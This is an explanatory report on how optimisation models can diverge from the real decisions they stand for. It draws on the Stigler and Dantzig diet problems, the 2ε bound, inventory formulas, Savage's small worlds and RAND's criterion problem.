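# Limits of model-based optimisation as a guide to real decisions

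## A model's optimum and the problem it stands for

Mathematical optimisation is the use of calculation to find the best choice among many. Railways and airlines use it to draw up timetables, delivery companies to plan truck routes, and investors to decide what to hold. It is a central tool of operational research (OR), called operations research in the United States, a discipline that uses quantitative models to advise organisations on decisions. OR took shape during the Second World War, when scientists and mathematicians worked on military logistics, and later moved into business and government.

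Optimisation works on a numerical description of a decision. Someone writes the description, a computer finds the solution that is best for the decision as described, and someone then carries that solution out. Whether it is also the best solution to the real decision, or even a tolerable one, depends on what the description left out or got wrong, and the calculation contains no information about either.

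### Problem and model

In this report, a *problem* is a situation in which someone must decide, including everything that matters to the outcome, whether or not it is written down. A *model* is a formal stand-in for the problem. Its decision variables are the quantities someone can choose. Its objective is a formula that turns any choice into one number, to make as large or as small as possible. Its constraints are the conditions a choice must meet, and its data are the numbers in the objective and constraints. The feasible set contains all the choices that meet every constraint, and the model's optimum is the feasible choice with the best objective value. Serra (2025), in *What is the Best Way to Do Something?*, an introduction for undergraduates, warns against confusing a problem with its model, since defining a problem comes before expressing it mathematically, and several models can stand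 for the same problem.

An example from Serra shows that leaving out one constraint can make a model's optimum the wrong answer to the real problem. A shopper wants 235 milligrams of potassium as cheaply as possible. An apple costs 49 cents and contains 214 milligrams, while an orange costs 50 cents and contains 232. The model's optimum is 1.013 oranges for about 51 cents. But shops sell whole fruit, and when the model includes that constraint, the optimum becomes two apples for 98 cents. Rounding the first answer would not have produced the second, because one orange falls 3 milligrams short and two oranges cost more than two apples.

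The version with divisible fruit is a linear programme. ("Programme" here is an old word for a plan and has nothing to do with computer code.) In a linear programme each further unit of a variable adds the same amount to the objective and to every constraint: ten oranges cost ten times as much as one and supply ten times the potassium. In one line:

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0

Here x lists the quantities to choose and c lists the unit costs, so c·x is the total cost. Each row of the table A shows how much of one requirement a unit of each item supplies, and b lists how much of each requirement the buyer needs. The last condition rules out negative purchases.

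Linear programmes tend to produce solutions with large amounts of a few items. If a linear programme of this form has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of items bought cannot exceed the number of requirements. A diet model with nine nutrients therefore has an optimal diet of at most nine foods, even if the shop stocks thousands.

### The cheapest diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how little a man could spend on food in a year and still get enough of nine nutrients, given 77 foods at the retail prices of August 1939. He knew of no direct method for finding the minimum. He removed foods that some combination of other foods beat on every count, experimented with the rest, and arrived at a diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans for $39.93 a year.

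Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig had such a method. His simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, improving the objective at each move, until no neighbouring corner is better. Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards tested the method by having nine clerks with desk calculators apply it to Stigler's data. They took about 120 man-days to find the optimum, $39.69. The diet Stigler had found by guesswork cost 24 cents, or 0.6%, more.

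The optimum replaces the evaporated milk with beef liver. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for its optimisation software, solves the model again in a fraction of a second and gets $39.66. At the listed price, the dried beans in the solution come to just over a pound a day. The solution has five foods and provides exactly the required minimum of five nutrients (calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C) and more than the minimum of the other four.

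The 24 cents measure how far a good guess fell from the model's optimum, but the model itself was much further from the problem of feeding someone. Professional dieticians of the time published low-cost diets priced at two or three times Stigler's figure, because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler himself wrote, in a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." He defended the exercise as a way to separate the cost of physical need from the cost of taste and custom. For that purpose, $39.69 is useful as the lowest cost of getting those nine nutrients from those 77 foods, though the diet itself is a poor menu.

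Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, compared the costs of the optimal diets from two models, using 392 foods on sale in the supermarkets of Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. The first model set limits on eleven nutrients and capped each food at 90 servings a month, or one per meal. Its optimal diet cost 51.8 cents a day and included both white and brown sugar at every meal. The second model added rules about variety and taste, such as no more than four candy bars a month, milk with breakfast cereal and tartar sauce with fish. Its optimal diet contained 68 foods and cost $1.15 a day, more than twice as much, and the two nutritionists Locks consulted thought it relatively good.

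INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from the American professional society for operations research, concedes that the diet model does not produce diets for people to follow literally, but says it has been of great value in mixing feed for chickens and cattle. The release announces a recalculation of Stigler's diet with 1998 prices and newer nutritional standards. It reports that the new optimum contained too little copper and polyunsaturated fat, and too much manganese. An optimum meets every constraint in its model by definition, so the model must have left out these requirements.

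### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear programme choose his meals. The new model included more than 500 foods and kept his intake under 1,500 calories a day. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he made the objective the feeling of being full rather than cost. Food tables don't list fullness, so he needed a criterion, a measurable quantity to stand in for it. After much thought he chose the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He punched the data into cards for RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife Anne that he would eat whatever came out, starting that evening.

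The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, nearly two tonnes. His source listed vinegar as a weak acid and wrongly gave its water content as zero, so every gram counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The opposite error, making a food look less filling than it is, would only have kept that food off the menu, and he would probably never have noticed.

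The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. This time the model was missing a limit on salt. He asked his doctor why the official nutritional requirements gave no maximum, and the doctor said there was no need because most people had enough sense not to take too much. The limit had been left to readers' judgement. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

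The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. With that bound in place, the following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses had replaced the bran. Molasses was a close substitute in the model because the two foods had similar nutritional contents. The fault here lay in the repair, which limited bran without expressing whatever makes eating two pounds of it a bad idea. With 500 foods in the model, Dantzig could have kept adding such bounds for quite some time. He did not change the objective in any of these repairs, although its measure of fullness deserves some suspicion for ranking molasses so highly.

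Anne ended the experiment. She told him she had found some good ideas in the menus and would now put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds. The computed menus had some value as suggestions to a person who knew a lot that the model did not include.

Dantzig published this some forty years after the events, and it reads like a story often told. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook section on the same subject, retells it with several litres of vinegar and says only that its truth is "not entirely out of the question". The lesson does not depend on the anecdote, since the textbook's own exercise also illustrates it. A restaurant owner must add vitamins and fibre to his dishes using carrots, cabbage and a stock of unsaleable pickled cucumbers from the cellar. With three variables and three requirements, the optimum costs 7 cents and puts 290 grams of pickled cucumber beside every dish.

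### True value, modelled value and the shortfall

Some notation makes the gap easier to discuss. Write f(x) for the true value of a decision x: how good the outcome is, all things considered, when someone sets out to carry x out. Write g(x) for its modelled value, the number that the objective assigns to it. Larger is better for both, so a cost enters with a minus sign. The model's optimum, m, has the largest g among the decisions its constraints allow. Let d be the decision with the largest f among those really available. Then

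shortfall = f(d) − f(m)

which is the real value lost by carrying out the model's optimum instead of the best available decision. It is never negative. Statisticians call the same quantity regret: *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) defines it as the true expected cost of the chosen decision minus that of the best one.

Only f appears in the formula. The modelled value g affects the shortfall only through the decision it selects, so a model that overstates the value of every option by one million has no shortfall if its optimum is the best decision. A decision maker usually cannot calculate the shortfall, because someone who knew f would optimise f directly. Researchers can calculate it in simulations, where they set the true values themselves.

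In *TACIT*, Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) use a toy example of a factory that illustrates the difference between the two scales. The factory must choose how many motors to produce (x) and how many machines to assemble (y). The model maximises g = 2x + 5y in whole numbers, subject to two capacity limits, 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4. The modeller has forgotten to require a motor for every machine, so the optimum is three machines and no motors, with g = 15. A planner who notices this changes the plan to two of each, with g = 14. The correction lowers the value by one point on the model's scale. But if a machine without a motor is worth nothing, the first plan's true value is 0 and the second's is 14, so the first plan falls short by 14.

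The planner's correction also doesn't show what is wrong with the model, because many different constraints, or different coefficients in the objective, would make two of each the optimum. The missing rule is one that experts know so well they never mention it, a kind of omission that Bouscary and colleagues consider common in practice. Their system uses a language model to propose repairs and checks them against users' past corrections. It recovered a model equivalent to the intended one in 78.9% of 38 test cases.

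A model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters makes it correct. The diet model was misspecified because it had no row for salt, and no change to the numbers in its other rows would have properly expressed a limit on salt. The vinegar entry, by contrast, needed only one corrected number.

### Two ways to simplify

Since f is out of reach, everyone who computes a decision has to simplify something. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) described two ways model builders had done this. One is to simplify the world until its optimum can be computed. The other is to give up the optimum and look for "satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world", which he called satisficing. "Neither approach, in general, dominates the other," he said.

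Simon's example of the first came from his own work. A company with fluctuating orders can keep its production and workforce steady by paying to hold stock. The best balance is in general very hard to compute. But if all the costs are assumed to be quadratic, growing with the square of the deviation from some ideal level, the best rule is a simple linear formula, and the company needs to know only the expected level of future sales, not how they might vary. The rule is optimal if costs are quadratic, but Simon noted that it is at best satisfactory for the actual factory.

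In the notation above, the first approach finds the exact maximum of a g that may be far from f, while the second searches less thoroughly through a g that is closer to f. Which approach reaches the higher f depends on whether simplification or incomplete search loses more, and that varies from case to case. Faster computing reduces some of these losses. Stigler's model took the clerks 120 man-days to solve in 1947 and, according to INFORMS, took an IBM 701 twelve minutes in 1953. But faster computing doesn't add a missing limit on salt, and Russell Ackoff, one of OR's pioneers, came to doubt that analysts could separate a problem from its surroundings to model it.

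### Where model and problem can differ

Several researchers have tried to catalogue the differences between a model and the problem it stands for. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) lists six sources of trouble: misspecified values, badly drawn boundaries around the decision, other people's divergent goals, faulty measurement, approximations without guarantees, and the habit of treating an optimum as a justification in itself. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in optimisation models written by language models according to whether they occur in the objective, the variables, the constraints or the code. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the reference optimal value still contained such errors.

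Most of these differences fall under five heads, and the diets supply an example of each:

- The objective can reward something other than what the decision maker wants, as dry weight did in place of fullness.
- The boundary can exclude things that the decision affects. None of the diet models contains a cook.
- The estimates can be wrong or too coarse. Stigler's table has a single row for apples, yet the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units with the variety.
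- The constraints can omit a real limit, such as the one on salt, or allow a choice that nobody has, such as 1.013 oranges.
- The decision can change the facts behind it. Stigler's prices held for one more shopper. If a whole country began to eat a pound of navy beans a day, beans would not stay at 5.9 cents a pound.

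## When a good model gives a good decision

Every model leaves things out, so a difference between a model and its problem is not in itself a reason to reject the model. People who use optimisation usually argue that if the model is approximately right, its optimum should be approximately the best decision. Under certain conditions, this can be proved in three steps.

### The 2ε bound

Suppose that the modelled value g is within some amount ε (epsilon) of the true value f for every option, and that the options in the model are exactly the ones available in reality. As before, m is the model's optimum and d is the best decision. Then

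f(m) ≥ g(m) − ε ≥ g(d) − ε ≥ f(d) − 2ε

The first step holds because the model is off by at most ε at m, and the last because it is off by at most ε at d. The middle step holds because m has the highest modelled value of any option, including d. So the shortfall, f(d) − f(m), is at most 2ε. If a model's estimate of every plan's value is within $1,000, the plan it ranks highest is worth at most $2,000 less than the best one.

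The bound cannot be tighter in general. Suppose the best plan is worth $10,000 and another is worth $8,000. If a model undervalues the first by $1,000 and overvalues the second by $1,000, it values both at $9,000, and the optimiser may choose the worse plan.

The argument also gives a bound for a particular pair of options, m and d. The model's error at x is e(x) = g(x) − f(x). Since g(m) is at least g(d), the shortfall is at most e(m) − e(d). An error that is the same for every option cancels out, and only errors that favour m over d can cause a shortfall.

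### What the bound needs

The condition that g is close to f for *every* option is much stronger than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model is right to the dollar about 999 plans and overvalues one further plan by $100,000. Its average error is only $100, but it will select the overvalued plan unless that plan is more than $100,000 worse than the best one. Dantzig's food table had a similar fault, with one wrong entry for vinegar among 500 foods. Maximisation favours options that the model overrates, which causes the optimizer's curse.

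The optimum is often an option that nobody has tried. A factory that has always run at between 70% and 90% of capacity has good records of its costs in that range. A model fitted to those records may be accurate there and still have its optimum at 100%, where the machines break down more often and nobody has measured how much more. Linear programmes are especially likely to have untried optima, because their optima lie at the corners of the feasible set.

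The proof also assumes that the model and the problem have the same feasible set. If the model excludes d, the middle step fails, because m is only the best of the options in the model. If the model allows something that nobody can do, the first step fails at m, since f(m) is then the value of trying and failing. The plan for three machines without motors had a modelled value of 15 and a true value of 0, so ε was at least 15, which was also the highest value in the model.

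Finally, ε measures the distance from the true value f. A hospital's scheduling model might forecast waiting times to the minute. But if the hospital wants healthier patients, and shorter waits are only part of that, we can't estimate ε from the accuracy of these forecasts.

These conditions are hard to check, so the bound rarely works as a guarantee. Introducing an error into a particular model and tracing its effect on the decision is often more informative.

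### The order quantity

One of the oldest models in OR does very well on this test. A shop sells D units of some product a year at a steady rate. Each order costs K to place, whatever its size, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs h. If the shop orders q units at a time, it places D/q orders a year and holds q/2 units on average, so its yearly cost is

C(q) = KD/q + hq/2

Larger orders reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at q* = √(2KD/h), the *economic order quantity*. Dividing the cost of any other order size by the lowest cost gives

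C(q)/C(q*) = ½(q/q* + q*/q)

in which K, D and h no longer appear. The extra cost depends only on the ratio between the order placed and the best order.

A shop sells 1,200 units a year, with K = $50 per order and h = $3 per unit per year. Its best order is 200 units, which costs $600 a year. If the owner believes that demand is 2,400, the formula gives an order of 283 units, too large by a factor of √2. Ordering that amount costs $636 a year, about 6% more than the minimum. The cost is the same if the owner believes that demand is 600, half its true level.

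| Demand misjudged by a factor of | Order wrong by a factor of | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 74% |

Because the formula takes the square root of demand, a percentage error in the demand figure leads to a smaller percentage error in the order. Cost also changes little near its minimum, so an order 10% too large raises it by less than half a percent.

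The forecast of cost is much worse than the decision. With demand set at 2,400 in the model, the modelled cost of ordering 283 units is $849, a third too high, while the shortfall is only $36. The 2ε bound is useless here because the error in the modelled cost is $60,000/q, which reaches $60,000 for an order of one unit. But that error is $300 at the best order and $212 at the chosen one, so the sharper form of the bound limits the shortfall to the difference, $88.

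Such formulas seem to have helped in practice. In his Nobel lecture, Simon mentioned "some agreement" that American firms had significantly reduced their average inventories by introducing formal procedures for deciding when and how much to reorder.

The tolerance covers only wrong values of D, K and h. Suppose the product spoils after a month. An order of 200 units is two months' supply, so the shop throws half of it away, and the formula has no term for spoilage. The owner could make the formula give a better order by raising h, but only if she already knew about the spoilage and roughly what order size she wanted.

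### The paint factory

Simon's example of a simplified world, the factory that smooths its production by holding stock, came from a study of a paint company in the 1950s with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. They wanted a rule for setting the workforce size and production rate in each coming period. They used quadratic functions to approximate all the costs, which included regular pay, hiring and layoffs, overtime, holding stock, late orders and setting up machines.

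The best rule is linear because the cost is assumed to be quadratic. A quadratic cost is lowest where its slope is zero, and its slope is a linear function, so the best decisions solve a set of linear equations. The quadratic cost also means that the company only needs to forecast average sales. If a factory prepares for sales of s and actual sales are S, the expected value of (s − S)² is (s − the mean of S)² plus the variance of S. The choice of s doesn't affect the variance, so the factory can ignore it.

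The drawback of a quadratic cost function is that it is symmetrical about its lowest point. In the model, holding 100 cans too few therefore costs as much as holding 100 too many, although a shortage may lose a customer and a surplus only takes up shelf space.

Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, proposed the sensible test that a new method should outperform the existing one even after fully accounting for the cost of obtaining the optimal decisions. A companion paper by Holt, Modigliani and Muth (1956), *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment*, reported that the rule passed. Its "hypothetical performance" was significantly better than the company's actual performance, as measured by independent cost estimates, among other things.

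More than twenty years later, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* called the rule "an implementation failure" because no company reported using it. The paper re-examined the original cost comparisons and found that the company could have achieved virtually all of the saving by adjusting its overall buffer stock once. Coordinating workforce, production and stock, which was the point of the optimisation, added almost nothing to the saving in the published figures. The paper acknowledges that the rule might do better elsewhere.

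Comparing a rule with existing practice measures how much better m is than what the company was doing, not the shortfall. If the company's buffer was poorly chosen, any competent rule will look good. But someone had to notice that the buffer was wrong, and the reappraisal had the benefit of hindsight. A model that only revealed such a mistake might have saved the company enough to cover its cost.

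Another paper, *Sensitivity Analysis of Cost Coefficient Estimates*, calculates how a 1% error in each cost coefficient changes the paint factory's first decisions, and how much that change costs. This is like putting the wrong demand into the order formula. The calculation assumes quadratic costs throughout, so it cannot detect a loss that arises because the real costs are not quadratic.

### Small worlds and the grand world

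Decision theory has a more general version of the same difficulty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out postulates for rational choice under uncertainty. He proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if they assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities.

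Applied without limit, the theory would require a person to list every possible state of the world and plan a whole life in advance. Savage called this complete description the *grand world*, and a simplified description made for one decision a *small world*. He illustrated the two attitudes with the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and as large if there are bridges that nobody can cross in advance.

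Savage did not think people could fully follow the first proverb. His son quotes him in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on this principle. According to the economist Ken Binmore (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside small worlds.

Each state in a small world groups together many states of the grand world. "Rain tomorrow", for example, covers both drizzle and floods. A small-world consequence, such as winning a picnic hamper, also covers many possibilities, and its value depends on details that the description leaves open. The small world leads to the same choice as the grand world if each group of states has its correct total probability and each consequence has the same expected utility whichever group it occurs in.

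A small world can be internally consistent and still contain the wrong probabilities. Suppose a woman considers rain and sunshine equally likely. A picnic hamper is worth 30 to her in sunshine and 10 in rain, so a bet that pays a hamper if the sun shines is worth 15, and a bet that pays one if it rains is worth 5. An analyst infers her probabilities from her betting, treating "a hamper" as a single consequence with the same utility in any weather. He concludes that she considers sunshine three times as likely as rain, and her bets for hampers will always be consistent with this. She then asks him whether to take an offer of $10 if it rains or $5 if it shines. With his probabilities the second offer is better ($3.75 against $2.50), but with her own the first is worth twice as much as the second.

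The philosopher James Joyce argued in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that a small-world choice is rational only if the person has reason to think she would make the same choice in the grand world. Being consistent within the small world does not give her that reason, as the hampers example shows.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) raises another objection to Savage's ideal. On Savage's view, everything left out of an analysis is already implicit in it, so making a further consideration explicit can never change the choice. The paper calls such changes "a fact of life" and recommends enlarging the small world as deliberation continues. In principle, this exposes a person to inconsistency, because an act chosen early may conflict with the one that longer thought would have recommended, and taking both would guarantee a loss. But nobody committed to the first act would also take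 the second.

Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) questioned whether the postulates have the authority Savage gave them. Experiments had shown that people often violate them, and the usual answer was that this is irrelevant to how people ought to choose. Shafer replied that Savage's argument relies on assumptions that those experiments refuted. People construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself while they analyse a decision. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy is close for an insurer with thousands of similar policies but remote for a couple deciding whether to emigrate.

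Other methods share this weakness with expected utility. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) responds to supporters of conviction narrative theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty choose using stories they find convincing. Greco accuses them of a double standard because they fault probabilistic methods for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small ones. Stories also leave things out, so the small-world problem gives little reason to prefer them to calculation, though it is still a good reason to distrust a calculation made without questioning its small world.

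### Choosing when every model may be wrong

Suppose a decision maker accepts that all the available models are simplifications. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for this case from axioms about preference. Their example is a policy maker who has several climate models and suspects that none of them is correct. With the notation adapted, the rule ranks each decision x by

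V(x) = min over p of { E_p[u(x)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

and chooses the decision with the highest V.

Q is the set of models that the decision maker has a scientific or other substantive reason to consider. Each model q in Q gives probabilities for the possible states of the world. p is any set of probabilities for those states, including ones that no theory supports, and E_p[u(x)] is the expected utility of x if p were true. c(p, q) is a penalty that is zero when p and q are identical and positive when they differ, so the inner minimum is the distance from p to the nearest model in Q. The outer minimum is the lowest sum of expected utility and this distance over all p, so probabilities that are bad for x matter less the further they are from the models. A decision ranks high if it does well under the models and doesn't do very badly under probabilities close to them.

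In the most tractable version, the penalty is λ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The rule then simplifies to

V(x) = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u(x)/λ)]

and needs no search over p. A small λ makes departures from the models cheap and so expresses a strong fear that they are wrong.

If a single model gives a new plan an even chance of a utility of 20 or 0, the plan's expected utility is 10, so a person who trusts the model chooses it over a safe plan worth 9. With λ = 100, the new plan's V is 9.5, which is still higher than 9. With λ = 10, its V falls to about 5.7, well below the safe plan. In that second calculation, the worst-case search lowers the probability of success from 50% to about 12%.

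As λ grows without limit, the fear disappears and the rule becomes the older max-min rule, which judges each decision by its lowest expected utility among the models in Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore interpret max-min as the rule of someone who doesn't know which model is right but isn't worried that all of them are wrong. An earlier draft, by Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), shows that the entropy version still relies on the models for simple bets. If every model in Q makes one event at least as likely as a second, the rule never ranks a bet on the second above a bet on the first for the same prize.

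This is probably as far as a formal rule can go in allowing for errors in its models, and it has two limits. First, the axioms do not fix λ, so the decision maker has to choose how much to fear that the models are wrong. Second, if there is a single model and it gives an event zero probability, any p that gives the event positive probability carries an infinite penalty, so the worst-case search excludes it. The rule then protects only against wrong odds on the possibilities that the model includes.

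### Model-land

*Escape from model-land*, an essay by two physicists, Thompson and Smith (2019), centres on such events. They use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world in which researchers test models only against other models and know every imperfection exactly. A "Big Surprise" is an event that matters in reality but that the model cannot produce. Thompson and Smith suggest that the economic models many central banks used before the crisis of 2007–8 may have ruled out a banking collapse, because those models contained no financial sector. Their list of signs that someone is living in model-land begins with trying "to optimise anything regarding the future".

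Part of Thompson and Smith's case concerns models that simulate change over time. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until it ruins the forecast (the butterfly effect). Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points and using the spread of results to estimate probabilities. This works if the equations are right. If they are slightly wrong, all the runs can drift away from reality together, even if the starting conditions are exact. Thompson and Smith call this the hawkmoth effect, and conclude that a slightly wrong model can eventually give wildly wrong probabilities. A small error in the equations therefore does not imply a small ε in the 2ε bound.

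How often this happens is in dispute. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), a reply to earlier versions of the argument, accepts that structural error seems in some cases to destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how common such cases are. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticism and defend the claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit in principle its ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. Whether a given model is unstable still has to be established case by case. The order-quantity formula has no such dynamics, so the argument does not apply to it.

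Much of what Thompson and Smith recommend holds whichever side is right. They distinguish between *weather-like* and *climate-like* tasks. In weather-like tasks, forecasters use the same model hundreds of times and can compare each forecast with the outcome. In climate-like tasks, the outcome arrives too late or only once. Forecasters can use the record from weather-like tasks to judge how far ahead to trust the model. Several days before the 2018 heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts of it were reliable enough for a network of humanitarian charities to act on them. But a detailed weather forecast for a date a year away contains less information than the historical average for that date.

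In tasks like climate prediction, the alternative is for experts to judge the model's limits and state that judgement alongside its results. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported a range that contained 90% of its models' results for global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged the chance that the real temperature would fall inside that range to be only about two in three. An optimiser that used the models' frequencies as real probabilities would have put the chance of a temperature outside the range more than 20 percentage points lower than the experts did.

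Even a long record of good forecasts shows only how accurate the model was under the decisions people actually took. The model's optimum may be a decision nobody has taken, in which case the record contains no outcomes for it.

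## Choosing what to optimise

Accurate forecasts are little help if they concern the wrong quantity. In the early 1950s, economists at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, called the difficulty of choosing a criterion for ranking options the *criterion problem*.

### The criterion problem at RAND

In one of RAND's first large studies, finished in 1950, engineers looked for the best combination of bombs and bombers for a single atomic strike on the Soviet Union. They ranked the combinations by ratios, such as the damage to Soviet war industry per pound of aircraft lost, and recommended a turboprop bomber, which the Air Force rejected. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, traces the criterion problem to a RAND paper of January 1951 that explained what was wrong with such ratios. Adding more of one input usually yields less and less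 extra output, and the input in the ratio is rarely the only scarce one. A design that saves a pound of aircraft at enormous expense scores well on damage per pound. The 1951 paper added that a fully correct criterion would have to measure the value of every outcome to society, and that nobody knew how to construct one.

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, brought the problem to the wider profession in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch, 1953). He complained that analysts usually took the first plausible formula that came to mind or, if they thought of several, tried them all and compromised among the results. He argued that an analyst who uses the wrong criterion answers the wrong question, and that operations research might then be "worse than useless" to its new clients in government and industry.

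His colleague Roland McKean explained why the right criterion is rarely available. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, distinguished between what people would like to maximise, such as a firm's profits or a nation's welfare, and the "proximate" indicator they can calculate. A machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts would like to know how each method would affect its profits. Since it can't trace every effect on future sales, it might look for the cheapest way to deliver everything within 48 hours. In the notation used so far, the firm wants to maximise f but uses g as its criterion.

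Even "profit" must be defined more precisely before anyone can maximise it. One policy may bring more profit this year and another more in five years, while a third is expected to bring more every year but carries a risk of huge losses. To rank them, managers have to decide how much they care about risk and delay, and McKean thought they knew this no better than anyone knows an individual's utility function.

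McKean also told a joke about a motorcycle policeman who chases a speeding driver. As the policeman closes in, the driver accelerates to 120 miles an hour and vanishes. The policeman concludes that his motorcycle has stopped, gets off to see what is wrong and wakes up beside a tree. He had been judging his own speed by how fast the gap was closing, which works as long as the car's speed is steady. Many indicators similarly follow the real aim closely in ordinary conditions, and people stop noticing that the two are different.

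### Ratios and scale

Ratios were the RAND economists' favourite example of a bad criterion. In a 1964 passage that Watts quotes, McKean compares two bombing systems. One would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion and the other 200 for $50 billion, or 4 per billion. The first has the better ratio, but it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

The economists' own test was gains minus costs. If destroying a target is worth v, the first system's net gain is 10v minus $1 billion and the second's is 200v minus $50 billion, so the second is better whenever v is above about $258 million. The first system has the better ratio whatever a target is worth, so an analyst who uses the ratio never has to consider v.

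Subtraction requires a value for v. Hitch and McKean conceded in a 1960 book that there was no generally accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed. Their test therefore shows what a ratio leaves out but doesn't provide a value for v. Outside the military, the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, likewise faults the benefit-cost ratios used to evaluate public policies because they don't account for a project's scale.

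### Ships in harbour

Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, showed how a sensible-looking criterion can fail. He was replying to an address by Koopman on common errors in operations research, which discussed how to arrange warships in a screen against submarines. The suggested measure of a screen's defensive value was the probability of keeping submarines from getting through.

Hitch pointed out that the best way to minimise penetrations is probably to keep all the ships in harbour. An analyst can rule that out by adding a constraint that the ships must sail. The best answer then appears to be an extremely dense screen. But dense screens use so many escorts that there can only be a few of them, and too little shipping may cross the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint for that, but getting shipping across was the purpose of the screens.

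Some invented figures show how much the choice of criterion matters. Suppose a navy has 60 escorts and each convoy contains 40 merchant ships. A submarine that gets through the escort screen sinks ten merchant ships.

| Escorts per convoy | Convoys | Chance of penetration | Ships arriving | Ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 60% | 408 | 72 |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 222 | 18 |
| 20 | 3 | 10% | 117 | 3 |

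The same forecasts lead to a different choice under each of three criteria. If the navy minimises the chance of penetration, it chooses 20 escorts per convoy and delivers the fewest ships. If it maximises arrivals, it chooses 5 and loses 72 ships, which may also be a mistake because a sunk ship can't sail again. If each sunk ship would otherwise have made four more crossings, subtracting those crossings from the arrivals makes 10 escorts the best choice, with a total of 150 against 120 and 105 for the other two options.

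Hitch drew two rules from the example. The criterion for a low-level problem must be consistent with the aims of the level above, which here means moving war supplies, and analysts should beware of criteria that need repeated constraints to prevent absurd results. Dantzig's diet model, for instance, needed successive limits on vinegar, bouillon cubes and bran. But needing another constraint doesn't prove that a criterion is wrong, since a limit on salt belongs in any diet model. The warning is stronger when the constraint only restores the purpose that the criterion left out, as a minimum number of crossings would here.

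Hitch also claimed that results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the choice of mathematical model, though analysts spent much more time debating the model. He said it was hard to find cases where the conclusions were not extremely sensitive to the criterion. He was judging from experience and cited a recent study of airport parking, but gave no count of cases. The claim doesn't hold when one plan is best on every plausible criterion. The criterion matters most when the options trade one good against another, as the convoy options trade arrivals now against ships later.

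### Who should choose the criterion

Some analysts avoided choosing a criterion by leaving the choice to the customer, although Hitch thought no self-respecting scientist would let a customer define the problem in his own field. Others listed every measure they could think of, had a computer optimise for each and recommended the option that came out best most often. Hitch called this "misplaced democracy" because it treats all criteria as equally good.

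He proposed more work on the criterion. Naval formations, for instance, have both offensive and defensive uses. He advised the analyst to look for a common measure of both, and warned against finding the best formation for each use and then somehow combining the two. If there is no common measure, the analyst should look for a formation that does nearly as well as any other on both counts, even if that means inventing a new one.

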